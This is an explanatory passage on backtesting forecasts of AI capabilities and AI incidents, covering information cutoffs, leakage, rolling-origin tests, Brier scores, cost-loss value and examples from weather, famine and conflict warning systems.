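# Backtesting Forecasts of AI Capabilities and AI Incidents

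## What a backtest is and what it can measure

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past cases. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only the information available on that date, and compares its predictions with what happened. Weather scientists call this a hindcast, and people who test question-answering forecasters sometimes call it pastcasting. Backtesting is faster than waiting a year to check a forecast about next year, because the outcomes are already known. For artificial intelligence (AI), the most important forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, and how often and how badly they will cause harm.

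### One replay, worked by hand

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how well the trend up to September 2024 would have predicted the capability of the best AI models over the following year. A single benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers score their models, is poorly suited to this because good models soon reach the top score. The researchers therefore fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to one scale of capability. They then drew a straight line through the leading models as of September 2024 and extended it. The line was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived that autumn.

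A reader can do a cruder version by hand from the printed figures. The best model listed from before the cutoff, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 1.81, and the frontier rose by an estimated 0.352 units a year until the spring of 2024. One more year at that rate gives a forecast of 2.16 for September 2025. The best model by then, GPT-5, scores 2.65, so the forecast was too low by 0.49, nearly half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was still closer than a forecast of no progress, which would have missed by 0.84.

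This exercise has the parts of a backtest: a question, an information cutoff (the latest date of any information the forecaster may use), a forecast, an outcome and a score. But it also uses information from after the cutoff. Ho and colleagues found the spring 2024 change of pace in data that runs well past the cutoff, so nobody in September 2024 could have known to use 0.352. The figure 1.81 wasn't available then either, because it comes from a fit that includes later models such as GPT-5. A strict replay would rebuild the whole scale from the September 2024 data vintage, meaning the figures as they stood on that date, before later corrections and additions. The forecast might barely change, but we can't know without running the replay.

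Enforcing the cutoff on a formula only requires deleting the later rows from its data. It is harder with a language model, which also brings what it learned in training to the test. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a replay environment for language-model forecasters, therefore lists a knowledge cutoff or release date for every model and starts its test period on 1 March 2026, after all of those dates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is only two weeks. Any route by which later knowledge reaches the forecaster is called leakage, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) is entirely about measuring it.

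### Moving the date forward

September 2024 was an unkind date to choose, and Ho and colleagues chose it for that reason: they call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". Another date would have flattered the same method. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, makes the general point that with a single split of the data, one outlier or sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a better one. The usual remedy is the rolling-origin test, also called expanding-window testing:

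1. Choose an early cutoff and rebuild the data as they stood on that date.
2. Fit the method to those data alone.
3. Record its forecast for a fixed distance ahead, and do not touch it again.
4. Score the forecast against the outcome.
5. Move the cutoff forward, let in the data that have since appeared, and repeat. The result is the error over all the cutoffs.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) describes much the same procedure and adds an easily neglected rule that the tester should choose the method's settings using an early period of history and freeze them before testing on the final period. Otherwise the tester tunes the method to the answers, which defeats the purpose of the cutoff.

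In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts of AI capabilities using 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each forecasting method to the oldest group and predicted the benchmark scores of the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth, for a total of three tests.

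A backtest can only use cutoffs that have enough recorded outcomes after them, so longer forecasts leave fewer cutoffs to test. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares business forecasts for a marketplace, using eight cutoffs three months apart and a six-month forecast from each. When it extended the forecasts to twelve months, only five cutoffs had a full year of outcomes after them. Consecutive six-month forecasts also share half their outcomes, so the eight tests are not independent.

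A close fit to known data is much weaker evidence than a backtest, because a flexible enough curve will pass close to points its maker has already seen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the economics of software, contains both kinds of evidence. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The study fits a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons and extrapolates to estimate when they reach a workday of 8 hours, a week of 40 and eventually a work-year of 2,000. It also runs a backtest, refitting the line using only models released before coding agents changed the market and comparing the result with models measured afterwards. The study acknowledges that this check "cannot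 validate the future path".

Forecasters record a live forecast before anyone knows the outcome. An early success appeared in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). Pimpale and colleagues followed their backtest with a live forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by January 2026. Knowledge of the outcome cannot leak into a live forecast, and if forecasters register all their forecasts beforehand, they cannot try many methods and publish only the one that happened to work.

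The drawback is the wait, which may be unavoidable for human forecasters. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting tools, points out in its post *Backtesting with LLMs* that a trader cannot forget the Brexit vote in order to say what he would have done before it.

### Scoring a probability

When the forecast is a number, the error is just the gap between forecast and outcome. Many questions about AI instead ask whether something will happen, and the forecaster answers with a probability. The common measure there is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecaster, uses throughout its comparison with people. With $p_i$ for the stated probability and $o_i$ for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not),

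$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The natural opponent is the base rate: how often events of this kind have happened before. Imagine four new benchmarks and the question, for each, whether any model will pass 90% within a year of launch. Of twenty earlier benchmarks, four went that fast, so the base rate is 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

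| Benchmark | Forecast | Passed 90%? | Squared gap, forecast | Squared gap, base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| C | 30% | no | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| D | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | 0.19 |

The forecaster's score is about a third better than the base rate's, but four questions are weak evidence that the forecaster is better. If A had fallen just short of 90%, the forecaster would have scored 0.275, worse than always saying 50%, and the base rate would have scored 0.04.

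Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires even more cases. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen, and checking this takes many forecasts near 70%. Calibration alone also shows little skill, since someone who gives the base rate for every benchmark may be perfectly calibrated and have no idea which ones AI systems will solve.

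The baseline a forecast is compared with matters as much as the forecast's score. For a quantity that drifts, the average of all past values is easy to beat. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) followed 19 open-source models over 12 datasets of dated items, and predicted each model's accuracy on the next period's items from its accuracy on earlier ones. Repeating the last year's score gave an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all earlier years. The paper forecast how fixed models perform on newer items, not how good new models will be. Even so, beating a historical average is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI capabilities.

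### Accuracy, value and the next case

In his classic paper *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) explained why a good score is not enough. He distinguished a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, the benefit people get by using it to make decisions. He also included consistency, whether the forecast matches what the forecaster really believes. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his blunter statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that a forecast that improves on a single measure of quality may even become less useful.

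Forecasts with similar Brier scores can differ greatly in how useful they are for decisions. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI deployments, two end in a serious incident. One forecaster gives every deployment the base rate of 2% and gets a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks excellent because 0 is perfect. A second forecaster gives 20% to ten deployments, including the two that go wrong, and 0% to the other ninety. Her score is 0.016, only slightly better. A safety team that delays any launch with a risk above 10% would delay nothing based on the first set of forecasts. Based on the second, it would delay both launches that went wrong and eight harmless ones. Whether those delays are worthwhile depends on the cost of a delay relative to the loss it averts, known as the cost-loss ratio.

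A more accurate forecast is not always more useful. Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% improves its score if the event happens, but doesn't help a team that would have acted at 10%. A method that doubles every risk scores badly, but may still be useful to someone who has learned to halve its estimates. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, greater accuracy did go with greater usefulness. When they chose which model to deploy by forecast accuracy rather than by the historical average, they more often chose the one that did best in the following period. They could show this only because they scored the choice of model as well as the forecast.

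A method's success on past cases may also not transfer to new ones. This has long been a problem in finance. FutureSearch says that strategies that made money in a backtest rarely keep making money, because the tester has fitted noise or misjudged the risk, or because other traders notice the pattern and it disappears.

A method that accurately predicts the capabilities of AI models a few months ahead can fail over a gap of years. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts a new model's capability from pairwise judgements against older reference models. On science tasks, the error in predicting models of early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. A backtest on neighbouring generations would not have revealed this last error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*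 (2025) similarly warns that forecasting skill over a few weeks may not carry over to longer periods.

The kind of question can change too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that a forecaster may be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores and badly calibrated on when machines will match people in all areas, a question with no resolved cases. It adds that forecasts influence what they predict, by attracting money and talent or by prompting regulation. A replay cannot capture this influence because nobody in the past acted on the replayed forecast, whereas people may well act on the next one.

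### Capabilities and incidents

Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm pose different problems for backtesting. A capability forecast may concern a benchmark score, a time horizon, or the date on which a developer finds that its model has reached a safety threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Running a test gives a number for a score or a time horizon, but the outcome for a threshold is less clear-cut because it depends partly on the developer's judgement of its own results.

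An incident forecast predicts the number, severity or type of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *AIA Forecaster* includes a question on whether people will widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. For the answer to be yes, the disaster must happen, AI must contribute to it, and enough people must find out and agree that it did. Forecasts of incident counts raise the problem of vintage again. Reports may arrive months after an incident, so the total for last spring that we look up today may differ from the total available to a forecaster last summer.

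### Where the practice comes from, and who wants it for AI

The accuracy of weather forecasts came under scrutiny early. Murphy's history of the subject mentions disputes over the accuracy of storm warnings that Admiral Fitzroy's department issued in Britain in the early 1860s, and the results that Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884 from his trial of tornado forecasts. These were live forecasts, checked afterwards. Hindcasts, in which a weather service runs today's model from the observations of a past date, came with computers. The word "backtest" comes from trading. FutureSearch describes a typical backtest of the rule that a company worth less than ten times last year's earnings is underpriced. The backtest lists every company that ever met this condition and calculates what an investor would have earned by holding them.

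Calls to validate AI forecasts came before the work of validating them. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should prioritize, and the top priorities included validating forecasts and finding ways to make them guide action. AI developers have the most immediate use for validation, because a company that must have safeguards ready before its models become dangerous needs to know how many months it has and how far to trust that estimate. Regulators and other officials face the same question with less information. Sarma and colleagues, who write mainly for the US government, want independent bodies to compare influential models of AI progress with outcomes as they occur, and want forecasts tied to particular decisions.

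Builders of forecasting tools would use backtests to find out which methods work. *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, suggests collecting historical data with strict cutoff dates to test them on. It treats backtests as less conclusive for tools that write whole scenarios. A scenario for 2030 can't be checked against the outcome until 2030, and *Design sketches* lists backtests on historical situations among several substitutes, none of which fully settles whether the tool has captured how events unfold or has only written a coherent story.

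## From a forecast to a decision with a price

Meteorologists measure a forecast's monetary value using a simple model of a user who can pay for protection against bad weather. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century. The model applies to any harm that someone can partly prevent by acting in time.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a company runs an AI service and decides each week whether to pay reviewers to watch it closely. The review costs $C$. A serious incident costs $L$, and reviewers avert a fraction $e$ of that loss if they are on duty. The company's expense for the week is then:

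| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $C + (1-e)L$ | $C$ |
| No review | $L$ | 0 |

If the probability of an incident is $p$, the company should expect to pay $C + p(1-e)L$ with the review and $pL$ without it. The review is the cheaper choice when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The fraction on the right is the cost-loss ratio. If a review costs 20 and averts 80% of a loss of 100, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. At a risk of 30%, seven reviews in ten will be unnecessary, but doing all ten still costs less than the losses they avert.

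The rule assumes the stated probability is calibrated, so users must first correct any miscalibration. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) does this for an ensemble, a set of runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. If events that half the runs predict happen only 40% of the time, the corrected probability for such an event is 40%.

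The rule also assumes that the company cares only about its average expense. A company that one incident could bankrupt should act at a lower probability. Richardson asks what risk of the full loss the user would find just as bad as paying the cost for certain. That risk becomes the threshold, and for a cautious user it is lower than the cost-loss ratio. The same question works for harms without an obvious price, such as deaths, which Zhu and colleagues concede a dollar figure cannot capture.

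### Relative value, worked through

Suppose incidents happen in 10 of 100 weeks. A forecaster issues 20 warnings, of which 8 precede an incident and 12 are false alarms, and misses the other 2 incidents. (The numbers are invented, and the costs are those above.)

| Policy | Weeks reviewed | Cost of reviews | Remaining losses | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 0 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
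| Always review | 100 | 2,000 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 2,200 |
| Review after a warning | 20 | 400 | 8 × 20 + 2 × 100 = 360 | 760 |
| Review with perfect forecasts | 10 | 200 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 400 |

Without a forecast, the company's best policy is never to review. The warnings save it 240 compared with that policy, and perfect forecasts would save it 600. Relative value is the ratio of the two savings:

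$$V = \frac{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{1{,}000 - 760}{1{,}000 - 400} = 0.40$$

Here $E_{\text{no forecast}}$ is the expense of the best policy that uses no forecast. Richardson developed the measure for the European weather centre's forecasts in an earlier paper, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000).

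A correct warning cuts an expense from 100 to 40, saving 60, and a false alarm wastes 20. The company therefore breaks even at three false alarms for each correct warning. With 24 false alarms instead of 12, its expense rises to 1,000 and the relative value falls to zero. With 30, the relative value is −0.2, and the company would do better to ignore the forecaster. Palmer and Richardson likewise advise returning to the best policy without a forecast whenever the value is negative.

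### Why one score cannot serve every user

The same 20 warnings are worth different amounts to companies with different costs. In the table, the forecaster's record is fixed and only the cost-loss ratio changes.

| Cost-loss ratio | Best policy without a forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | always act | −0.22 |
| 0.05 | always act | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | either | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | never act | 0.40 |
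| 0.40 | never act | 0 |
| 0.50 | never act | −0.40 |

An incident follows 8 of the 20 warnings, or 40%, and 2 of the 80 weeks without a warning, or 2.5%. Users whose ratio lies between 0.025 and 0.4 gain from the warnings. Someone with a ratio of 0.02 should act even in weeks without a warning, and someone with a ratio of 0.5 shouldn't act even after one. The gain is largest when the ratio equals the base rate, here 10%, because that user has the hardest choice without a forecast. Richardson shows that the gain generally peaks at the base rate.

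Real forecasts have the same kind of curve. Richardson examined single yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Probabilities from the ensemble helped a much wider range of users because each user could act at a different threshold.

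Curves like these can overstate the forecast's value if the analyst picks each user's best threshold after seeing the outcomes. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that the actual value may be lower when conditions change or the sample used to choose the threshold is small. Zhu and colleagues guarded against this by calibrating their ensemble on data from February 1999 and measuring its value on data from April to June.

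The Brier score hides this variation between users, but it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) explains that a forecaster minimises her expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Rescaled to measure improvement over the base rate, the score also equals the overall economic value to a population of users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios. But real users are probably not spread evenly. The studies Richardson cites found ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the ensemble's rescaled Brier score was only 0.06, yet the users best placed to benefit could get about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

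A forecast can also have a better Brier score than another and still be less useful to a particular user. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two hypothetical tests for a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the condition. The sensitive test detects 190 of them and wrongly flags 400 healthy people, while the specific test detects only 100 but wrongly flags only 40. The specific test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even after each result is converted to the probability of disease that it implies. Yet the sensitive test detects 90 more patients and leads to 360 more unnecessary treatments, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

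Medical researchers make this comparison with net benefit, which counts hits and subtracts false alarms at a discount set by the user's threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

At a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test's net benefit is 0.169 and the specific test's is 0.098. Treating everybody without testing gives 0.158, so the specific test is worse than no test, even though it has the better Brier score. The two tests tie at 20%, and above that the specific test has the higher net benefit. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold, so that readers can see which model has the highest net benefit at their own threshold. A decision curve normally includes treating everyone and treating no one as baselines.

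Net benefit and relative value use the same rule. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold by comparing the gain from treating a sick patient with the loss from treating a healthy one. For the company these are 60 and 20, so the threshold is 20/(20 + 60), again 25%. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12/3 = 0.04. Multiplying that by 60, the saving from a correct warning, and by 100 weeks gives the 240 in the worked example. The decision curve has the advantage that an analyst can draw it without knowing anyone's costs.

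The direction of an error matters too. Assel and colleagues shifted one prediction model's probabilities up or down. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but it was more useful at a threshold of 5%, with a net benefit of 0.158 against 0.148. Other popular measures share this problem. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) examined the F1 score, which is common in machine learning. They found that it also ranked a more specific test highest in a cancer example where doctors should prefer the most sensitive one.

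### Lead time and limited budgets

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they are made. Zhu and colleagues compared forecasts from one to seven days ahead and found that their value fell as the lead time grew. The ranking of methods also changed. One day ahead, users with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5 did better with a single forecast than with the ensemble, but by five days almost all users did better with the ensemble.

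But an early warning leaves more time to act, and that can outweigh its lower accuracy. Suppose the company can wait for a later forecast that catches 9 of the 10 incidents with only 3 false alarms. The reviewers then have less time to prepare and can avert only 40% of the loss from each incident caught. The 12 reviews cost 240 and the remaining losses come to 640, for a total of 880. The later forecast is more accurate on every measure but saves half as much, 120 instead of 240.

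The late forecast still has a higher relative value, 0.60, because relative value measures a forecast against a perfect one issued at the same time, and even a perfect late forecast would save only 200. A comparison across lead times should therefore use the saving itself.

The cost-loss rule also assumes that the user can afford to act whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost. If the company has money for only 10 reviews and cannot tell which of its 20 warnings carry the most risk, it has to choose at random and can expect half the saving it would get from reviewing all 20. To choose better, it needs a ranking of the weeks by risk.

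Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score for this kind of problem. A health authority has $K$ units of some resource, such as ventilators, to divide among several regions. It uses the forecast to choose the division with the smallest expected shortage, which means making the probability of running short as equal as possible across the regions. After the outcome, the score counts only the shortage that a better division could have avoided. If region $i$ received $x_i$ units and needed $y_i$,

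$$\text{Allocation score} = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i) - \max\Big(0,\, \sum_i y_i - K\Big)$$

In their example, the forecast average need is 1 unit in one region and 4 in another, so the authority divides 10 units as 2 and 8. The regions turn out to need 1 and 10. The shortage is 2 units, of which 1 was unavoidable, so the score is 1. A forecast with both averages doubled would give the same division and the same score, because the division depends only on the relative needs.

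Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US states during the first Omicron wave, with 15,000 units to share out. For 3 January 2022, a model called JHUAPL-Bucky ranked second of ten on the weighted interval score, a standard accuracy measure for forecasts that give ranges, but had the third-worst allocation score. Allocating units by its forecasts would have sent too many to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too few to Florida and California. The model with the best allocation score that day, CU-select, had tended to predict too few admissions but better predicted which states would need more than others.

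Averaged over 13 weeks, however, dividing the resource by population, with no forecast, left less avoidable shortage than any individual model did. Only the forecasting hub's main ensemble did better, with an average avoidable shortage of 389 units against 464 for the population rule. The allocations were hypothetical and the forecasters did not know they would be scored this way, so the result may understate what they could have done. It is still a good reason to include a simple no-forecast policy in any backtest that scores forecasts by the decisions they lead to.

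### Warnings that people stop heeding

The expected saving is 240 if the company acts on every warning. If it acts on only three in four, chosen without regard to which are right, the saving falls to 180. It falls further if earlier false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss model. It assumes that users follow a larger share of warnings when the forecaster reserves them for higher probabilities. In the simplest version, users follow 60% of the warnings from a forecaster who warns only above 60%, and every forecast probability is equally common. When protection costs very little relative to the loss, the ordinary rule is to warn at almost any risk, but the best threshold in this version is about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for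 early warnings of severe weather.

How much a higher warning threshold helps depends on how well users tolerate false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and fairly tolerant users, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% could cut the expected expense by more than half. With rare events and very intolerant users, the gain was below 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rarely issued. The model is weakest in its assumption about how false alarms affect users' response, a relationship Roulston and Smith call poorly understood.

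Evidence on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of warnings that had been false was one standard deviation higher. The study compares places, which may differ in ways it could not measure. Mackie (2023) distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for the UCL Warning Research Centre, and writes that people usually keep responding after a single false alarm if they understand why it happened.

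Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to publish honest probabilities and leave the threshold to the user. Forecasters then don't have to guess other people's costs and patience, but users still have to use the probabilities well. Bolton and Katok (2018) report in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies found people can make better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, though not as good as they could be.

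### What would have happened otherwise

Every estimate of money saved compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A costed backtest therefore depends on three assumptions that its outcome data cannot settle.

A forecast's value depends on what people would have done without it, so an analyst can make a forecast look more valuable by comparing it with a foolish alternative. The worked example assumes the company would have followed the best fixed policy, which is never to review, and the forecaster then saves it 240. If the company would have reviewed every week out of caution, the forecaster saves it 1,440. If its engineers would have caught 5 of the 10 incidents on their own, with 5 false alarms, they would have spent 800, and the forecaster saves only 40.

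Zhu and colleagues distinguish prescriptive studies, which assume that users make the best possible use of a forecast, from descriptive ones, which measure the value that existing users get. Most backtests must be prescriptive, because nobody received the warnings they replay. The savings they report are therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate, since users might not have heeded the warnings.

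The example assumes that reviewers would have averted 80% of the loss. With the same forecasts, the saving would fall from 240 to 80 if they could avert only 60%, and to zero at 50%. A tester who is unsure of this fraction should report the saving over a range of values. In this example, uncertainty about the reviewers matters at least as much as the number of false alarms.

### Warnings that prevent the event

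The cost-loss table assumes that acting reduces the loss but does not change whether the event happens. Protecting an orchard, for example, does not prevent frost. Gerding and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly. Their score covers hospital beds and ventilators, which are used to treat people who are already ill, and excludes vaccines, which change how many people fall ill.

Many warnings are meant to prevent the event they predict, and when they succeed, they look like false alarms. Suppose the company's reviewers stop 6 of the 8 incidents that the forecaster correctly predicted, and do nothing to reduce the losses from the other 2. The log then shows 4 incidents in 100 weeks and 18 warnings with no incident after them. The company has spent 400 on reviews and lost 400 to incidents, for a total of 800, compared with the 1,000 it would have lost without reviews. But an analyst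 who assumes that the same 4 incidents would have happened without reviews will put the cost of never reviewing at only 400, and will conclude that the forecaster doubled the company's expenses.

A backtest can avoid this by using a period when nobody was acting on such warnings. The tester must then make an assumption about how well the action would have worked. In live use, before anyone acts, forecasters should record how likely the event is if nobody does.

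Both kinds of test benefit from a rule that fixes in advance what probability triggers action, what the action is and who pays for it. In a backtest, the tester can apply the rule to each old forecast instead of guessing, with hindsight, what a sensible manager would have done. In live use, the company can compare weeks just above the threshold with weeks just below it. If the threshold is 25%, weeks with a forecast risk of 24% and 26% should be about equally dangerous, but only the 26% weeks get a review. If incidents are much rarer just above the threshold than just below it, the reviews are probably preventing them. The company could learn more by tossing a coin to decide which weeks near the threshold to review, if it can accept leaving some of them unreviewed.

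Both comparisons need many forecasts near the threshold, and a company with ten incidents in two years may have only a few. They also measure the average effect of acting, so nobody can tell from them whether a particular week was quiet because the alarm was false or because the reviewers prevented an incident.

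## Costed replays in weather, famine, conflict and finance

Researchers in several other fields have tested warnings on past disasters, and some have also priced the decisions those warnings would have led to. Their studies show how a costed backtest works with hundreds of cases, and which of its assumptions remain weak even then.

### Aid released on a forecast

The Red Cross and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, run schemes that release money before a flood, drought or storm when a forecast passes a threshold. Each agency fixes the trigger, the action and the budget in advance. Drawing on flood and storm warnings, EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, argues that designers of warning systems for armed conflict should first decide what early actions are possible, and then choose the data and the time frame. In practice, organisations often hire data analysts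 before deciding what their models are for.

An agency can test a flood trigger with a hindcast, by comparing the dates on which it would have fired with the recorded floods. Suppose a river had 6 damaging floods in 30 years. Each release costs $0.5 million and averts $1.5 million of losses if a flood follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Trigger: forecast chance of a flood | Releases | Before a flood | In vain | Floods missed | Losses averted | Money released | Net saving |
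|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | $4.5m | $2.5m | $2.0m |

The two triggers save the same amount, but the looser one releases $2 million when no flood follows, compared with $1 million for the stricter one. A donor who dislikes false alarms will prefer the stricter trigger, but people living by the river will prefer the looser one because it helps them in four floods instead of three.

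Six floods are too few to show which trigger is better. If the forecast before one flood had peaked at 69% instead of 71%, the stricter trigger's saving would have halved. The $1.5 million is also uncertain, because nobody in the replay received the aid. Counting every release in vain as pure waste overstates the loss, because cash is still useful to a poor family when no flood comes.

### Famine projections

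The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985. Its reports rate food insecurity in each area from 1 (minimal) to 5 (famine) and project the rating for the coming months. Governments and aid agencies use the reports to plan relief. The projections are live forecasts, and an evaluator can test them by comparing each one with the rating in a later report.

Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, found that 84% of projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 were correct. Accuracy dropped sharply where food insecurity was worse, and FEWS NET tended to project worse conditions than it later reported. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) found 78% accuracy in reports since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen. The two figures aren't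 directly comparable. Backer and Billing divided the map into equal squares, so a large area with a single rating counted many times. The 2024 evaluation counted each combination of district and livelihood once, whatever its size or population.

The 2024 evaluation also tested three simple rules. Repeating the last rating was right about 76% of the time (the paper prints "0.76%", evidently a slip). Taking the worse of the last two ratings was right 74% of the time, and repeating the rating from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time. FEWS NET therefore beat repeating the last rating by only two percentage points.

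This comparison probably understates how useful the projections are, because a rule that always predicts no change can never warn of a deterioration. Suppose that, of 100 areas, 76 keep their rating, 12 get worse and 12 improve. The no-change rule is right 76 times and misses all 12 deteriorations. A forecaster who correctly predicts 8 of the deteriorations and 6 of the improvements, but wrongly predicts a change in 12 stable areas, is right 78 times. Her accuracy is barely higher, yet an aid agency could prepare for two thirds of the deteriorations. (These numbers are also invented. The evaluation doesn't report how many deteriorations FEWS NET caught.)

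Accuracy also depends on how stable a country is. It was about 92% in Uganda, which is food secure most of the time, but 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan. FEWS NET's rainfall forecasts for Somalia were badly wrong in late 2019, when heavy rain after a long drought caused flash floods and drove many people from their homes. In South Sudan, the evaluation attributes most of the errors to sudden violence. Average accuracy was about 3% lower from 2020 onwards than in 2017–2019, even though more data had become available.

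Aid makes the errors hard to interpret, because relief that arrives in time can make a correct projection look like a false alarm. Successful aid would produce the pattern that Backer and Billing found, too many severe projections in the worst areas, and they report that differences in humanitarian response appear connected to accuracy. But excessive caution would produce the same pattern. In the summer of 2020, FEWS NET overestimated how much COVID-19 would worsen hunger in the short term, and projected emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur. FEWS NET's maps mark areas that would probably be at least one class worse without aid, so an evaluator could partly address the problem by scoring those areas separately.

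FEWS NET also makes both the projections and the later ratings, so an analyst who expected a crisis may be quicker to see one. The 2024 evaluation mentions the World Food Programme's household surveys as an alternative check, though each survey measures only part of food security.

Neither evaluation estimates the value of any decision. To do that, a tester would need to know how much food an agency sends for each projected class, how much harm that food prevents, and how much good it would have done elsewhere.

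### A costed backtest of conflict warnings

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, assigned costs to decisions based on conflict forecasts. For each month, they predicted which of more than 190 countries would see armed conflict break out after being at peace the month before. A single death in organised fighting counts as an outbreak. The forecasts use the time since the last fighting and the topics of more than 4 million news articles. They ran a rolling-origin test over every month from February 2005 to August 2020, rebuilding the topics and the statistical model each month.

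News archives suit backtests because old newspaper articles stay as they were published. Statistical agencies, however, revise economic figures, and Mueller and Rauh warn that some standard predictors of conflict therefore contain later information. The data they use on deaths may have a milder form of this problem, since the paper introducing the dataset dates from 2013. But a forecaster in 2006 would have known roughly where people were fighting, so this probably made little difference.

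Given one month before an outbreak and one quiet month, the model assigns the higher risk to the right one about 92% of the time. But almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of earlier fighting, and a model that uses only the conflict history does just as well. For countries with at least ten years of peace, the conflict history alone gets 53%, where chance is 50%, and adding the news raises this to 79%. The risk of an outbreak in these countries is only about 0.2% a month, so even a model that ranks the months fairly well gives many false alarms.

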